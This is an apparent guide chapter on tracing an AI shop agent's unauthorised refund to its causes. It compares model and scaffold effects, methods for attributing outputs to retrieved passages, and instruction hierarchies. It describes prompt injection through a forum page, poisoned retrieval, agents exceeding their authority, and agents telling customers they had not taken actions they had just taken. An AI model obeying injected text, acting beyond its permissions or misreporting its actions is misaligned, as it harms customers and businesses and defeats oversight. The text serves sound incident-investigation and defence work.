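Suppose the shop tests two models with two scaffolds, one of which marks search results as untrusted text. It runs two batches of 200 refund requests on each model-scaffold pair and records the rate of unauthorised refunds.

| | Scaffold in the incident | Scaffold that marks untrusted text | Average |
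|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the incident | 28% and 32%, average 30% | 10% and 14%, average 12% | 21% |
| Another model | 8% and 12%, average 10% | 6% and 10%, average 8% | 9% |
| Average | 20% | 10% | 15% |

The failure rate for the incident's model is 6 points above the overall mean, and the rate for its scaffold is 5 points above. Adding both to the mean predicts a failure rate of 26% for the pair. The actual rate is 30%, so the interaction residual is +4 points. Squaring each effect and summing over the eight batches gives 288 for the model (44% of the total), 200 for the scaffold (31%), 128 for the interaction (20%) and 32 for run-to-run variation (5%).

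The interaction matters in practice because the new scaffold prevents 18 bad refunds per 100 requests with the incident's model but only two with the other model. A positive residual doesn't by itself identify a bad pair. The safest pair in the table, which fails on 8% of requests, also has a residual of +4, because all four residuals in a two-by-two table are the same size.

The 20% due to the interaction belongs to neither the model nor the scaffold alone. Assigning all of it to the scaffold would raise the scaffold's share from 31% to 51%, while assigning all of it to the model would raise the model's share from 44% to 64%. Dividing it between them requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value.

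### What the experiments found

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable leading models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model matters more, but the designs of the two studies differ considerably.

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per pair and task |
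|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 coding tasks | 2 |
| Shi and colleagues | 8 models, each with 2 of 4 scaffolds | 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | 107 medical tasks | 3 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 274 general work tasks, plus 26 with images or other media for 7 models | 1 |
| Liu and Han | 7 × 3 | 45 hard coding tasks, plus 445 others for 4 models | 1 to 3 |
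| *When Agents Fail* | 4 × 4, or 3 × 4 on two benchmarks | 6 benchmarks | 4 |
| Huyut | 4 × 5 | 156 banking cases | 1 |

In the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, replacing the simplest scaffold with the most elaborate one raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model under one scaffold changed them by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each benchmark and found a larger range across models (0.451) than across scaffolds (0.087), a ratio of 5.2. The two ratios aren't on the same scale because variance is a squared quantity, and a variance ratio of 7.8 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.8 between typical differences in score.

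*MedicalHarness* measured all four components of the variance. On average across its four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58%, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. The shares differed widely between tasks. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold accounted for 25% alone and 40% with the interaction. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run variation accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

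The scaffolds mostly affected whether an agent answered. Wang and colleagues compared scores on the calculations and history questions that an agent had answered under every scaffold. In eight of ten comparisons, these scores differed by 0.02 to 0.06, while the share of runs that produced an answer differed by as much as 0.54. An investigator should separate runs that ended in a wrong action from runs that stopped early, because a scaffold can affect one much more than the other.

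Liu and Han reran each model with the same scaffold and no other changes, a control that most earlier comparisons had lacked. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a plain rerun, while changing the model changed 26%. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, one was 3.4 points behind another, a statistically significant gap that would have looked like a scaffold effect on its own. When the researchers combined the runs, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

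Some pairs of model and scaffold nonetheless perform very differently from what the averages for each would suggest. *When Agents Fail* analysed 52,168 runs in 111 settings, including two systems in which the model and scaffold came as a fixed pair. On one set of coding tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 36% with Codex CLI and 32% with OpenCode, while MiniMax M3 solved 31% with Codex CLI and 63% with OpenCode.

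The same study calculated interaction residuals for valid completion, meaning that a run ends normally and produces a result that can be scored, whether right or wrong. Kimi K2.7 with Codex CLI had a residual of −17.6 points on the coding tasks and +14.4 on a test of long-context planning. These and other deviations averaged +0.1 over six benchmarks, so the interaction isn't visible in the average alone.

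Ending normally is also weak evidence of success. On a benchmark of office work lasting several simulated days, Kimi with Codex CLI completed every run validly but scored 12 out of 100, while with OpenCode it completed 88% validly and scored 70. In 6.75% of the Codex CLI runs, the model described an action without requesting it. Those runs scored almost the same as the others, so this doesn't explain the low score.

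The largest interaction was in *Harness-Bench*. For nine of the ten models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points on general tasks. For Qwen3.8-27B, they differed by 39.2 points, from 65.1 with OpenCode to 25.9 with Goose. The residual for Qwen with Goose, calculated from the published scores, is about −24 points. Goose had the highest score of all seven scaffolds with GPT-5.6 Terra and with GLM-5.3-Flash, so it is not a poor scaffold in general.

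Yao and colleagues found that Qwen kept requesting a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models read the files through the command line. This failure comes from the combination of model and scaffold, because either a different model or the missing tool would have avoided it. It explains at most 13 points of the 39-point gap, because the bad requests occurred on 33 of 261 inspected tasks. In some other runs, Qwen worked out the main decisions and then kept reconsidering the details without writing a plan.

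Huyut's study is the closest to the refund case because it counted forbidden actions rather than unsolved tasks. One Qwen model was the best of the four models with the reviewer, handling 93.6% of cases correctly, but the worst when it had to search for the bank's policy, at 82.1%. The overall test for an interaction was inconclusive (p = 0.07). Retrieval was probably part of the difficulty, since violations across the four models occurred in 17.1% of cases where the search found no relevant section of the policy and in 10.3% of the other cases.

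### Why the results disagree

The choice of models and scaffolds explains much of the disagreement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and built three deliberately different scaffolds. The simplest had no retries or checks, while the most elaborate checked every step and could return to an earlier state. Shi and colleagues used models ranging from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, with scaffolds already in use. Each experiment was likely to find more variation in results from the layer its designers had varied more.

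The variance shares for the *Harness-Bench* scores depend heavily on which models are included. With all ten models, the model accounts for 51% of the variance in the general scores, the scaffold for 11% and the interaction for 38%. Without the two models that the researchers ran on their own machines, the shares are 31%, 28% and 41%. The interaction share includes run-to-run variation because each model-scaffold pair ran only once per task.

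The type of task matters too. Some of the benchmarks Shi and colleagues used are sets of exam-style questions, which give a scaffold much less to do than a long coding task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and comparable leading models, so the 5.2-fold difference doesn't refute it.

Liu and Han's results are harder to reconcile with the claim because their coding tasks come from the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. They found an average difference of only 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold that gives the model one command-line tool and never shortens the history. A simple scaffold can evidently do well, but the simplest one in the other experiment was a deliberately weak baseline. Developers have probably already fixed the worst faults in widely used scaffolds.

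Comparing existing scaffolds requires software to connect each one to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Some reported scaffold effects may therefore come from the connecting software. Testing all models with one scaffold avoids this problem, but the resulting ranking of models may not hold under another scaffold.

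In the comparison that produced the 5.2-fold difference, Shi and colleagues ran each model with a common scaffold and with its own developer's scaffold, but not with a competitor's. The data therefore can't show whether Claude Code suits Claude models better than it suits GPT models, and the statistical model has no interaction term.

Researchers also count the scaffold's share differently. Wang and colleagues say that the scaffold and its interaction with the model account for about a quarter of the variance. They could equally have added the interaction to the model's share, which would then be 70%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also group the interaction with the scaffold, but this makes little difference in their experiment. Based on their published average scores, the scaffold accounts for 88%, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%.

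The model usually seems to matter more than the scaffold when the models differ greatly in ability and the scaffolds are established products. The scaffold can matter as much or more when the models are closely matched, or when the scaffold lacks something the model or task needs.

### From benchmark scores to one refund

A variance share describes how scores differ across a set of systems and tasks. If models account for 58% of the variance in benchmark scores, that does not mean the weights caused 58% of the espresso machine refund, or that there is a 58% chance they caused it.

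A fault present in every system tested adds nothing to the variance. If none of the scaffolds requires approval for refunds, the missing approval step gets a share of zero, even though adding it could have stopped the refund.

Agents in Huyut's experiment similarly got about a third of the loan-cancellation cases wrong under all five scaffolds, mostly because they miscounted the days since the customer had signed. Huyut concludes that a scaffold can't change whether a model is able to count days. But a scaffold could count the days in code and give the model the answer, which none of the five did. In an early pilot, the cases stated the number of days, and the agents got at least 97.3% of cases right under every scaffold. Scaffolding could therefore probably prevent many of these failures, though the pilot isn't proof because it was also easier in other ways.

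A strong interaction between model and scaffold on a benchmark is a reason not to blame either alone for an incident. To find out whether the two interacted in the refund case, the shop has to test each model with each scaffold on that case. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend at least two of each, as in the constructed table, and Liu and Han's results are a good reason to repeat the test for every combination. In that table, replacing only the model cuts the failure rate from 30% to 10%, replacing only the scaffold cuts it to 12%, and replacing both cuts it to 8%. Someone who tested only one of the single replacements would blame whichever layer they had replaced, and would have good evidence for doing so.

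The faults found in these studies also suggest checking the incident's logs for signs such as responses cut off at the length limit, rejected tool calls and missing tool results. The conversation with the customer can be misleading. In an exploratory analysis of the violations in Huyut's study, the agent told the customer in 26% of them that it had not taken an action it had just taken, so anyone who read only the conversation would have concluded that it had correctly refused.

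## Tracing an output to retrieved documents

Agents in Huyut's simulated bank broke the rules more often when the search had missed the relevant section of the policy, but a model may not use the right document properly even when the search finds it. An investigator has to separate retrieval faults from reading faults, because rebuilding the search index won't fix a reading fault. In a retrieval fault, the search misses the passage the model needed or returns a wrong or poisoned one. In a reading fault, the right passage is in the context, but the model ignores or misreads it.

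### Separating retrieval faults from reading faults

The investigator tests each suspicion with a separate rerun, editing the context after the search has finished so that the search can't replace a removed document with another.

| Suspected fault | Change to the context | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the right passage | Put a known-good passage in place of an irrelevant one | The failure rate falls |
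| The search returned a wrong or poisoned passage | Remove that passage | The failure rate falls |
| The model ignored or misread the right passage | Keep that passage and remove all the others | The failure continues, or it stops because the other passages had distracted the model |
| The model answered from memory | Remove all the documents | The model gives the same wrong answer |

More than one test can be positive. Removing the injected sentence almost ended the unauthorised refunds, but if the search had also missed the shop's refund policy, inserting the policy might have reduced them too. If the failure stops when only the right passage remains, the investigator should put the other passages back one at a time, because one of them may have been poisoned.

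Reruns take time, so investigators can first sort failures using the logged context alone. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases. Searching the context for the text of the correct answer, which investigators often know by the time they examine an incident, matched them in 81%.

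An error suggests a reading fault if the retrieved context was sufficient to answer the question, and a retrieval fault if it wasn't. Joren and colleagues found many errors of both kinds in leading models of 2024. In Musique, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient. Models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context, partly from memory and partly by guessing, so a correct answer doesn't show that retrieval worked. Having documents also made the models less likely to decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents, but only 18.6% when it had some.

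A sufficient context can still contain the wrong answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, because the retrieved text included a joke from Reddit. The joke answers the question, so the context would probably count as sufficient and the error as a fault in how the model read it, even though the obvious fix is to remove the joke.

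The refund example has a similar problem. If the forum page is the only relevant result, the context gives a clear answer (refund in full) and counts as sufficient. If the search also returns the shop's policy, the two pages contradict each other, so the context counts as insufficient. Retrieving the correct document would therefore change the label from a reading fault to a retrieval fault. Sufficiency labels are useful for sorting thousands of logged errors, but diagnosing a single incident requires the reruns.

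### Answers from memory

Asking the question without documents shows whether the model can produce the answer from its weights, but not whether it did so when it had the documents. To test this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a value, such as a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that gave the false value had relied on the passages, while one that repeated the original value had relied on its weights.

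Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, was tested on 220 claims whose value it could also produce without documents, and it followed the edited passage in 191 of them. Asking a model without documents can therefore identify memory as a possible source of an error, but a substitution is needed to find out whether memory was the actual source.

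The false value has to be believable. Qwen2.5-14B answered from memory in 8.5% of cases when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and in 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The false value also has to replace every copy of the true one. An early version of the experiment changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a page headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the true year. Leaving the titles unchanged roughly doubled the measured rates.

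In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer included both the false value from the edited document and the true one, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never produced such answers. Today's leading models are much larger and may produce them more often, which would make the test harder to interpret.

### How ContextCite estimates contributions

Removing a suspect passage requires a suspect, and a long context can contain hundreds of sentences. Context attribution estimates how much each passage in the context contributed to a given output. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the task under that name, along with a method that works as follows:

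1. Split the context into $d$ sources, such as documents or sentences.
2. Draw random subsets of the sources, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. For each subset, compute the probability that the model would give the original response. The model writes nothing new at this step, and only assigns a probability to each token of the recorded text.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which sources were present. Its coefficients are the estimated contributions.

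Let $v$ be a list of ones and zeros marking which sources stay, $C_v$ the context that remains, $Q$ the question and $R$ the original response. ContextCite converts the probability to log odds, which can take any value and therefore suit a linear model better:

$$g(v) = \log\frac{p(R \mid C_v, Q)}{1 - p(R \mid C_v, Q)}$$

It then chooses the coefficients $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g(v_j) - b - \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_{ji}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

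over the $n$ subsets. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large coefficients and sets most of the small ones to exactly zero, so the fitted model is sparse. This is what keeps the cost low. If only $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number of subsets needed grows roughly as $k \log d$. In one of the paper's examples, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Suppose the search returned four passages for the espresso machine complaint: the shop's refund policy, the forum page, a page on delivery times and a cleaning guide. The response to explain is the call to the refund tool for $400. With all four passages, its probability is 30%. Six random subsets give these results:

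| Policy | Forum page | Delivery times | Cleaning guide | Probability of the refund call | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | | Kept | 30% | −0.85 |
| | Kept | Kept | | 57% | 0.30 |
| Kept | | Kept | Kept | 0.08% | −7.15 |
| | | | Kept | 0.25% | −6.00 |
| | Kept | | Kept | 57% | 0.30 |
| Kept | | | | 0.08% | −7.15 |

Ignoring slight shrinkage from the penalty, the fit gives a constant of −6.00 and coefficients of +6.30 for the forum page, −1.15 for the policy and zero for the other two passages. The forum page multiplies the odds of the refund by about 540 ($e^{6.3}$). The policy reduces them by about two thirds, so it did affect the output, but not enough to offset the forum page. With only four passages, the investigator could test all 16 possible subsets, but sampling is worthwhile for longer contexts.

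Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 subsets, it matched or beat both removing one source at a time and estimates based on attention, gradients and similarity of wording. They also found evidence of reading faults. Llama-3-8B's answers improved on average when they gave it only the sources that had contributed most to its first answer. It had already used those sources, so the rest of the context had probably been distracting it.

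ContextCite also ranked the injected text first in more than 95% of successful prompt injections. Some of these tests were small, with 20 handwritten attacks and 22 that a search algorithm had produced. The method did worse when an injection changed the output only slightly, for example by adding a false mention of "10-ball" to a mostly correct answer about a pool player. In another apparent miss, the model refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire rather than to the planted text. That attribution was correct, because the model refused the topic even without the attack.

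### One response, or the failure in general

ContextCite explains the exact wording of one recorded response. If the agent also wrote the customer a paragraph of apology, its exact wording would be improbable under every subset, and some coefficients would reflect that wording rather than the refund. The investigator can avoid this by scoring only the tool call.

Scoring only part of a response causes a different problem, because the model's earlier text stays in place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The passage with his birth year may get no credit for the second statement, because the first already gives the year. Similarly, if the agent wrote "I'll refund you in full" just before the call, removing the forum page would hardly change the probability of the call.

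The method also requires the probability of a given text, which providers of closed models generally don't reveal. Without it, the investigator has to rerun the incident many times on each subset and count the failures, which means 6,400 runs at 200 for each of 32 subsets. But the count includes every unauthorised refund, however the agent words it, so for the refund this would be the better experiment even if the probabilities were available.

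### Passages that duplicate or complete one another

Redundant passages can mask each other's influence on an output, as redundant lines in a system prompt do. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one passage correctly gives the release date of a television series and another contains an instruction to output that same date, so removing either one changes almost nothing. Testing each passage by itself misses passages that affect the output only in combination. For example, the model needs both a passage stating that Alice is taller than Bob and one stating that Bob is taller than Charlie to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

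ContextCite's random subsets reduce both problems, but its coefficients can't tell them apart. Suppose two passages can together raise the log odds of a failure by 10:

| Passages kept | Rise if either is enough | Rise if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| **Coefficient of each passage** | **5** | **5** |

A passage's coefficient here is the average with the passage minus the average without it. If either passage alone is enough, the coefficient is 10 minus 5, and if the model needs both, it is 5 minus 0. The coefficient is 5 in both cases, but the shop has to delete both passages in the first case and only one in the second.

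More copies make it worse. With $m$ interchangeable passages, each gets only $1/2^{m-1}$ of the effect, because a passage makes a difference only in subsets that lack all its copies. Five copies get a sixteenth each, which adds up to less than a third of the total. An attacker who plants many copies of an injection therefore makes each one look less important. The investigator can counter this by grouping near-identical passages and dropping each group as a unit. (Whole layers can mask each other in the same way.)

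As in a system prompt, deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Deleting whole documents avoids most of these changes in meaning, but it can only trace the output to a document, not to a sentence within it.

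To check a fit, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few subsets and comparing the linear model's predictions for them with the real probabilities. In the table above, the model would be wrong by 2.5 for every combination of passages, which would be a sign that the passages don't act separately.

### Estimating interactions with SPEX

One remedy is to add terms for combinations of passages. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the model's score under any subset as

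$$\hat f(m) = \sum_{k \in K} (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle}\, \hat F(k)$$

where $m$ marks the passages that remain and each $k$ stands for a group of one or more passages. The factor $(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}$ is +1 if an even number of the group's passages remain and −1 if an odd number do. For the two passages in the table, the pair's coefficient $\hat F$ is −2.5 if either passage is enough and +2.5 if the model needs both, so its sign gives the answer that ContextCite's coefficients could not.

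The number of combinations makes the problem difficult, since a thousand passages form almost 500,000 pairs. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and that each usually involves fewer than five passages. It chooses which subsets of passages to test according to an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. SPEX treats the changes in the model's scores as the noisy signal and decodes them to find the combinations that matter.

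Kang and colleagues report that on long inputs SPEX reproduced models' scores up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately. But SPEX needs far more runs, about $C\,2^b\,t \log n$ by their estimate, with $C = 3$, $b = 8$ and $t = 5$ in their experiments. Assuming a base-2 logarithm, as is usual for such codes, a thousand passages would take about 38,000 runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is a follow-up designed to need fewer.

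The combinations are also hard to verify. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document, SPEX's combinations agreed with the sentences that people had marked as necessary. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that people had marked a plain list, which doesn't show how the sentences combine. The review also notes that Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

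An investigator studying one incident rarely needs it. ContextCite can reduce a long context to about five suspect sources. These have only 32 combinations, so the investigator can test them all. Grouping duplicates beforehand lowers the risk that the shortlist omits them.

### Faster methods and methods for agents

ContextCite takes at least 32 scoring runs for every output it explains. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce this cost with a method called AT2. It uses attention weights, which determine how much each of a model's many attention heads draws on each earlier token. Averaging these weights over all the heads gives good estimates for some models and poor ones for others, so AT2 learns how far to rely on each head:

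$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $s$ while the model produces the response. Training fits $\theta$ to predict the effects of random deletions and takes about 64,000 model runs. After that, each attribution takes less than half the time of a single run and is about as good as one from a separate fit for each output with many subsets.

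Training AT2 takes about as much computation as tracing 2,000 outputs at 32 runs each. It therefore suits a company that wants to trace every response its system gives, but not an investigator who needs to explain a single refund. AT2 also needs the attention weights, which only someone running the model can access. Because it learns to predict the effects of deletions, it probably has the same weaknesses as deletion itself.

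TracLLM is intended for very long contexts. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group and keeps the five with the highest scores. It then splits those groups in half and repeats the process until each group contains one passage. This takes at most about 60 group scores, though each score can require several model runs.

TracLLM also handles passages that mask one another's effects. In many of the orders that a Shapley value averages over, a passage adds little because a duplicate is already present or another passage it depends on is still missing. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest contributions, for example the top fifth, which makes masked passages easier to find. But the scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they can rank passages but not measure each one's share of that effect. In a test by Wang and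 colleagues against PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false passages in a knowledge base, TracLLM found 89% of the planted passages on one dataset.

Different aspects of an agent's action can also come from different sources. The forum page may have led the shop's agent to issue a refund, while the $400 figure came from the order record. A method that gives each passage a single score for the whole action doesn't separate the two influences. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes the auditor's question as an input and doesn't need access to the agent's model.

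A small open model reads the record of the run in place of that model. It is given two options, the action the agent took and an alternative without the aspect in question, such as proceeding without committing to $400. The method then measures how much a small change to each token in the record would shift the choice between them, and gives extra weight to tokens related to the question. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass (a calculation that runs through the network in reverse) for each small model.

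On 1,041 test questions about the actions of agents in simulated settings, a combination of three small models picked the right source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the records and answered directly. The difference is statistically borderline (p is about 0.06 if the two results are treated as independent). One of the three small models, Qwen3.5-2B, did worse with the new method than with ContextCite, ranking the right source first in 38% of cases rather than 42%.

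In this test, the right source is the step marked in the benchmark's human-checked annotations. Liu and colleagues state that their traces describe the visible record, not what caused the agent's model to act. Small models whose choices were more like those of the agent's model did not consistently rank the sources better, and some ranked them better than the agent's model did. This result illustrates the difference, because it is what one would expect if the benchmark mostly rewards careful reading of the record.

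| Method | Access it needs | Cost for one output | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | The probability of a given text | 32 scoring runs or more | Ranked injected text first in over 95% of attacks |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than half a run, after 64,000 for training | About as good as a separate fit for each output |
| TracLLM | The probability of a given text | Several runs for each group of passages | Found 89% of planted passages on one dataset |
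| Query-conditioned attribution | Only the record of the run | Three passes through each small model | Picked the annotated source in 64.5% of cases |

These results come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. ContextCite or TracLLM is the natural choice for finding a poisoned passage, because both measure the effect of removing text from the model's input. Query-conditioned attribution is better for choosing what to test when investigators can't access the model.

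### Support and cause

A retrieved passage supports an answer if the answer follows from it, and causes the answer if the model would have answered differently without it. If the model misreads a passage, the passage can cause an answer it doesn't support. A passage can also support an answer without affecting it, for example when it repeats information already in the model's weights.

The citations that many systems attach to their answers show, at best, which documents support the answer. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a retrieval system in which a separate module selects the supporting documents after the answer is complete. The module reduces the average number of listed documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing the quality of the answers. The shorter list is more useful to readers, but a document that the module removed may still have shaped the answer.

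A citation that the model writes as it answers isn't evidence that the cited passage caused the claim either. In the experiment that replaced values in the passages, Abbas and colleagues found that the four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as to claims that came from the passages. The edit had removed the original value from every passage, so none of the citations attached to claims from memory could support them.

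Four automated citation checkers should have exposed these cases but did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary use well, since memory and document usually agree, and checking whether the document supports the answer then can't show which one produced it. It doesn't fit their experiment, because the passages there gave a different value from the one in the answer. The checkers apparently missed the changed number, and a better checker might have caught it.

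Context attribution doesn't reliably separate memory from documents either. On Qwen2.5-7B's claims, ContextCite scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although only 35 of those claims came from memory. After a passage is deleted, the model can still give the same answer from memory or from another passage, whereas a false value inserted into the documents forces it to choose between that value and the one it remembers. The best method Abbas and colleagues compared measured how much the documents changed the model's probabilities at the disputed value. It scored 0.79 on average, but more than half of the claims it flagged were false alarms. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) instead looks for signs of memory in the model's internal computations, but does not claim to identify the source of any single output.

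Attackers can exploit the difference between a passage that supports an output and one that caused it. Wang and colleagues found that injected instructions can make a model cite the wrong passages. A search log, or a label recording where each document came from, would at least show that an outsider wrote the forum page, but not whether the page affected the output.

Suppose the shop's agent had told the customer it was refunding her "in line with our refund policy" and linked to the policy page. An investigator who trusted the citation would conclude that the model had misread the policy, and might start by rewriting the page. But in the four-passage example, removing that page raises the probability of the refund from 30% to 57%, so the page was making the refund less likely.

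## Tracking where instructions came from

A model can follow a stranger's instructions because it has no separate input for instructions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that at every turn, the scaffolding joins all the messages in the conversation into one string that it gives to the model. Tags mark each message's role, and the model learned their meaning in training, but nothing forces it to act on them.

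Other areas of computer science keep instructions and data explicitly apart. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, found that no model they tested did this well, and that prompt changes and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model itself so that instructions and data have different internal representations from the first layer on, a change that a business renting its model can't make.

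Models also infer a text's source from how it sounds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activations, which role the model assigned to a text. When the text's tag conflicted with its writing style, the activations mostly followed the style. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2% succeeded where the classifiers found the least confusion and 70% where they found the most. The forum sentence in the refund case is about what support agents must do, so it sounds like one of the shop's own rules, and the search-result tag may have done little to counter that.

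### What the log leaves out

Three texts in the refund case favoured settling the complaint quickly: the customer's message, Monday's sentence about not escalating, and the forum page. A full log contains all three, followed by the call to the refund tool. The call contains only an order number and a $400 amount, which both match the shop's order record. An investigator who searched the call for words from each source would find none from the forum page and rule it out, even though removing the page's injected sentence stopped the unauthorised refunds in all 200 reruns.

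Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, call this implicit control influence, meaning that a source changes which action the agent takes, but none of the source's content appears in the action. They describe two other ways in which the link to a source is lost. An agent may reword a text so thoroughly that none of its phrases remain, or it may save the text to memory and act on it days later, in a session whose log doesn't mention the original document.

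### The instruction hierarchy

If models always obeyed the highest-ranked instruction, an investigator could tell from the message roles whose instruction an action had followed. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to behave this way. They ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For conflicts, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. Its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, though it also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

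OpenAI has since added a developer role. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool, and applies one rule at each step down. Of the responses that the higher roles allow, only those that also satisfy the next role's instructions remain allowed. If there are none, the model should ignore the next role's conflicting instructions, and the set of allowed responses stays the same.

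Read literally, this rule may not forbid the refund. If the system prompt tells the agent to settle complaints but doesn't state the refund policy, a full refund doesn't conflict with anything ranked above the forum page. It conflicts with the shop's policy page, but the agent finds that page through the same search, and it has the same rank. Ranking the shop's page above a stranger's would take more levels, and models handle many levels badly. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts among many levels, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 42.7% accuracy. GPT-5.4 reached 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on two-level tests.

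Even with few levels, models don't follow the order of priority reliably. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that kept adapting, and its average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, its robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so it still failed about one time in eight. McCauley (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, found that models put the system prompt above the user in 84.6% of conflicts on average, but the user above a tool result in only 69.6%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found no common order among eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. Those conflicts concerned formatting, wording and style, so the same models may behave differently in conflicts that involve safety.

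The hierarchy is still useful for deciding whose instruction an agent should have followed. It can't establish whose instruction the agent did follow.

### The same words in a different role

Because the scaffolding assigns the roles, a badly chosen role can itself contribute to a failure. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, measured how much roles matter by showing models identical false claims under different ones. They inserted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's own reasoning and asked it to check its work. In the other arms they also added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. The outcome was how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong:

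| Model and task | No copy | Copy in a user message | Copy in a tool result | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten combinations, at least one new role raised the rate significantly, and the most effective role raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The typical effect is smaller, because that range includes only the best of four variants for each combination.

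The extra copy might have drawn attention to the error whatever its role. Chen and colleagues checked this by putting the second copy inside the model's reasoning, which raised the rate by only 6.7 points. In another control, Qwen2.5-72B identified 16.7% of the errors without a copy, 40% with a copy in a wrapper that named no role, and 70% with the copy in memory. So the role accounted for 30 points of the 53-point increase. The role mainly affected whether a model mentioned the error. Models often reached the right final answer without mentioning it, and no role significantly changed final-answer accuracy.

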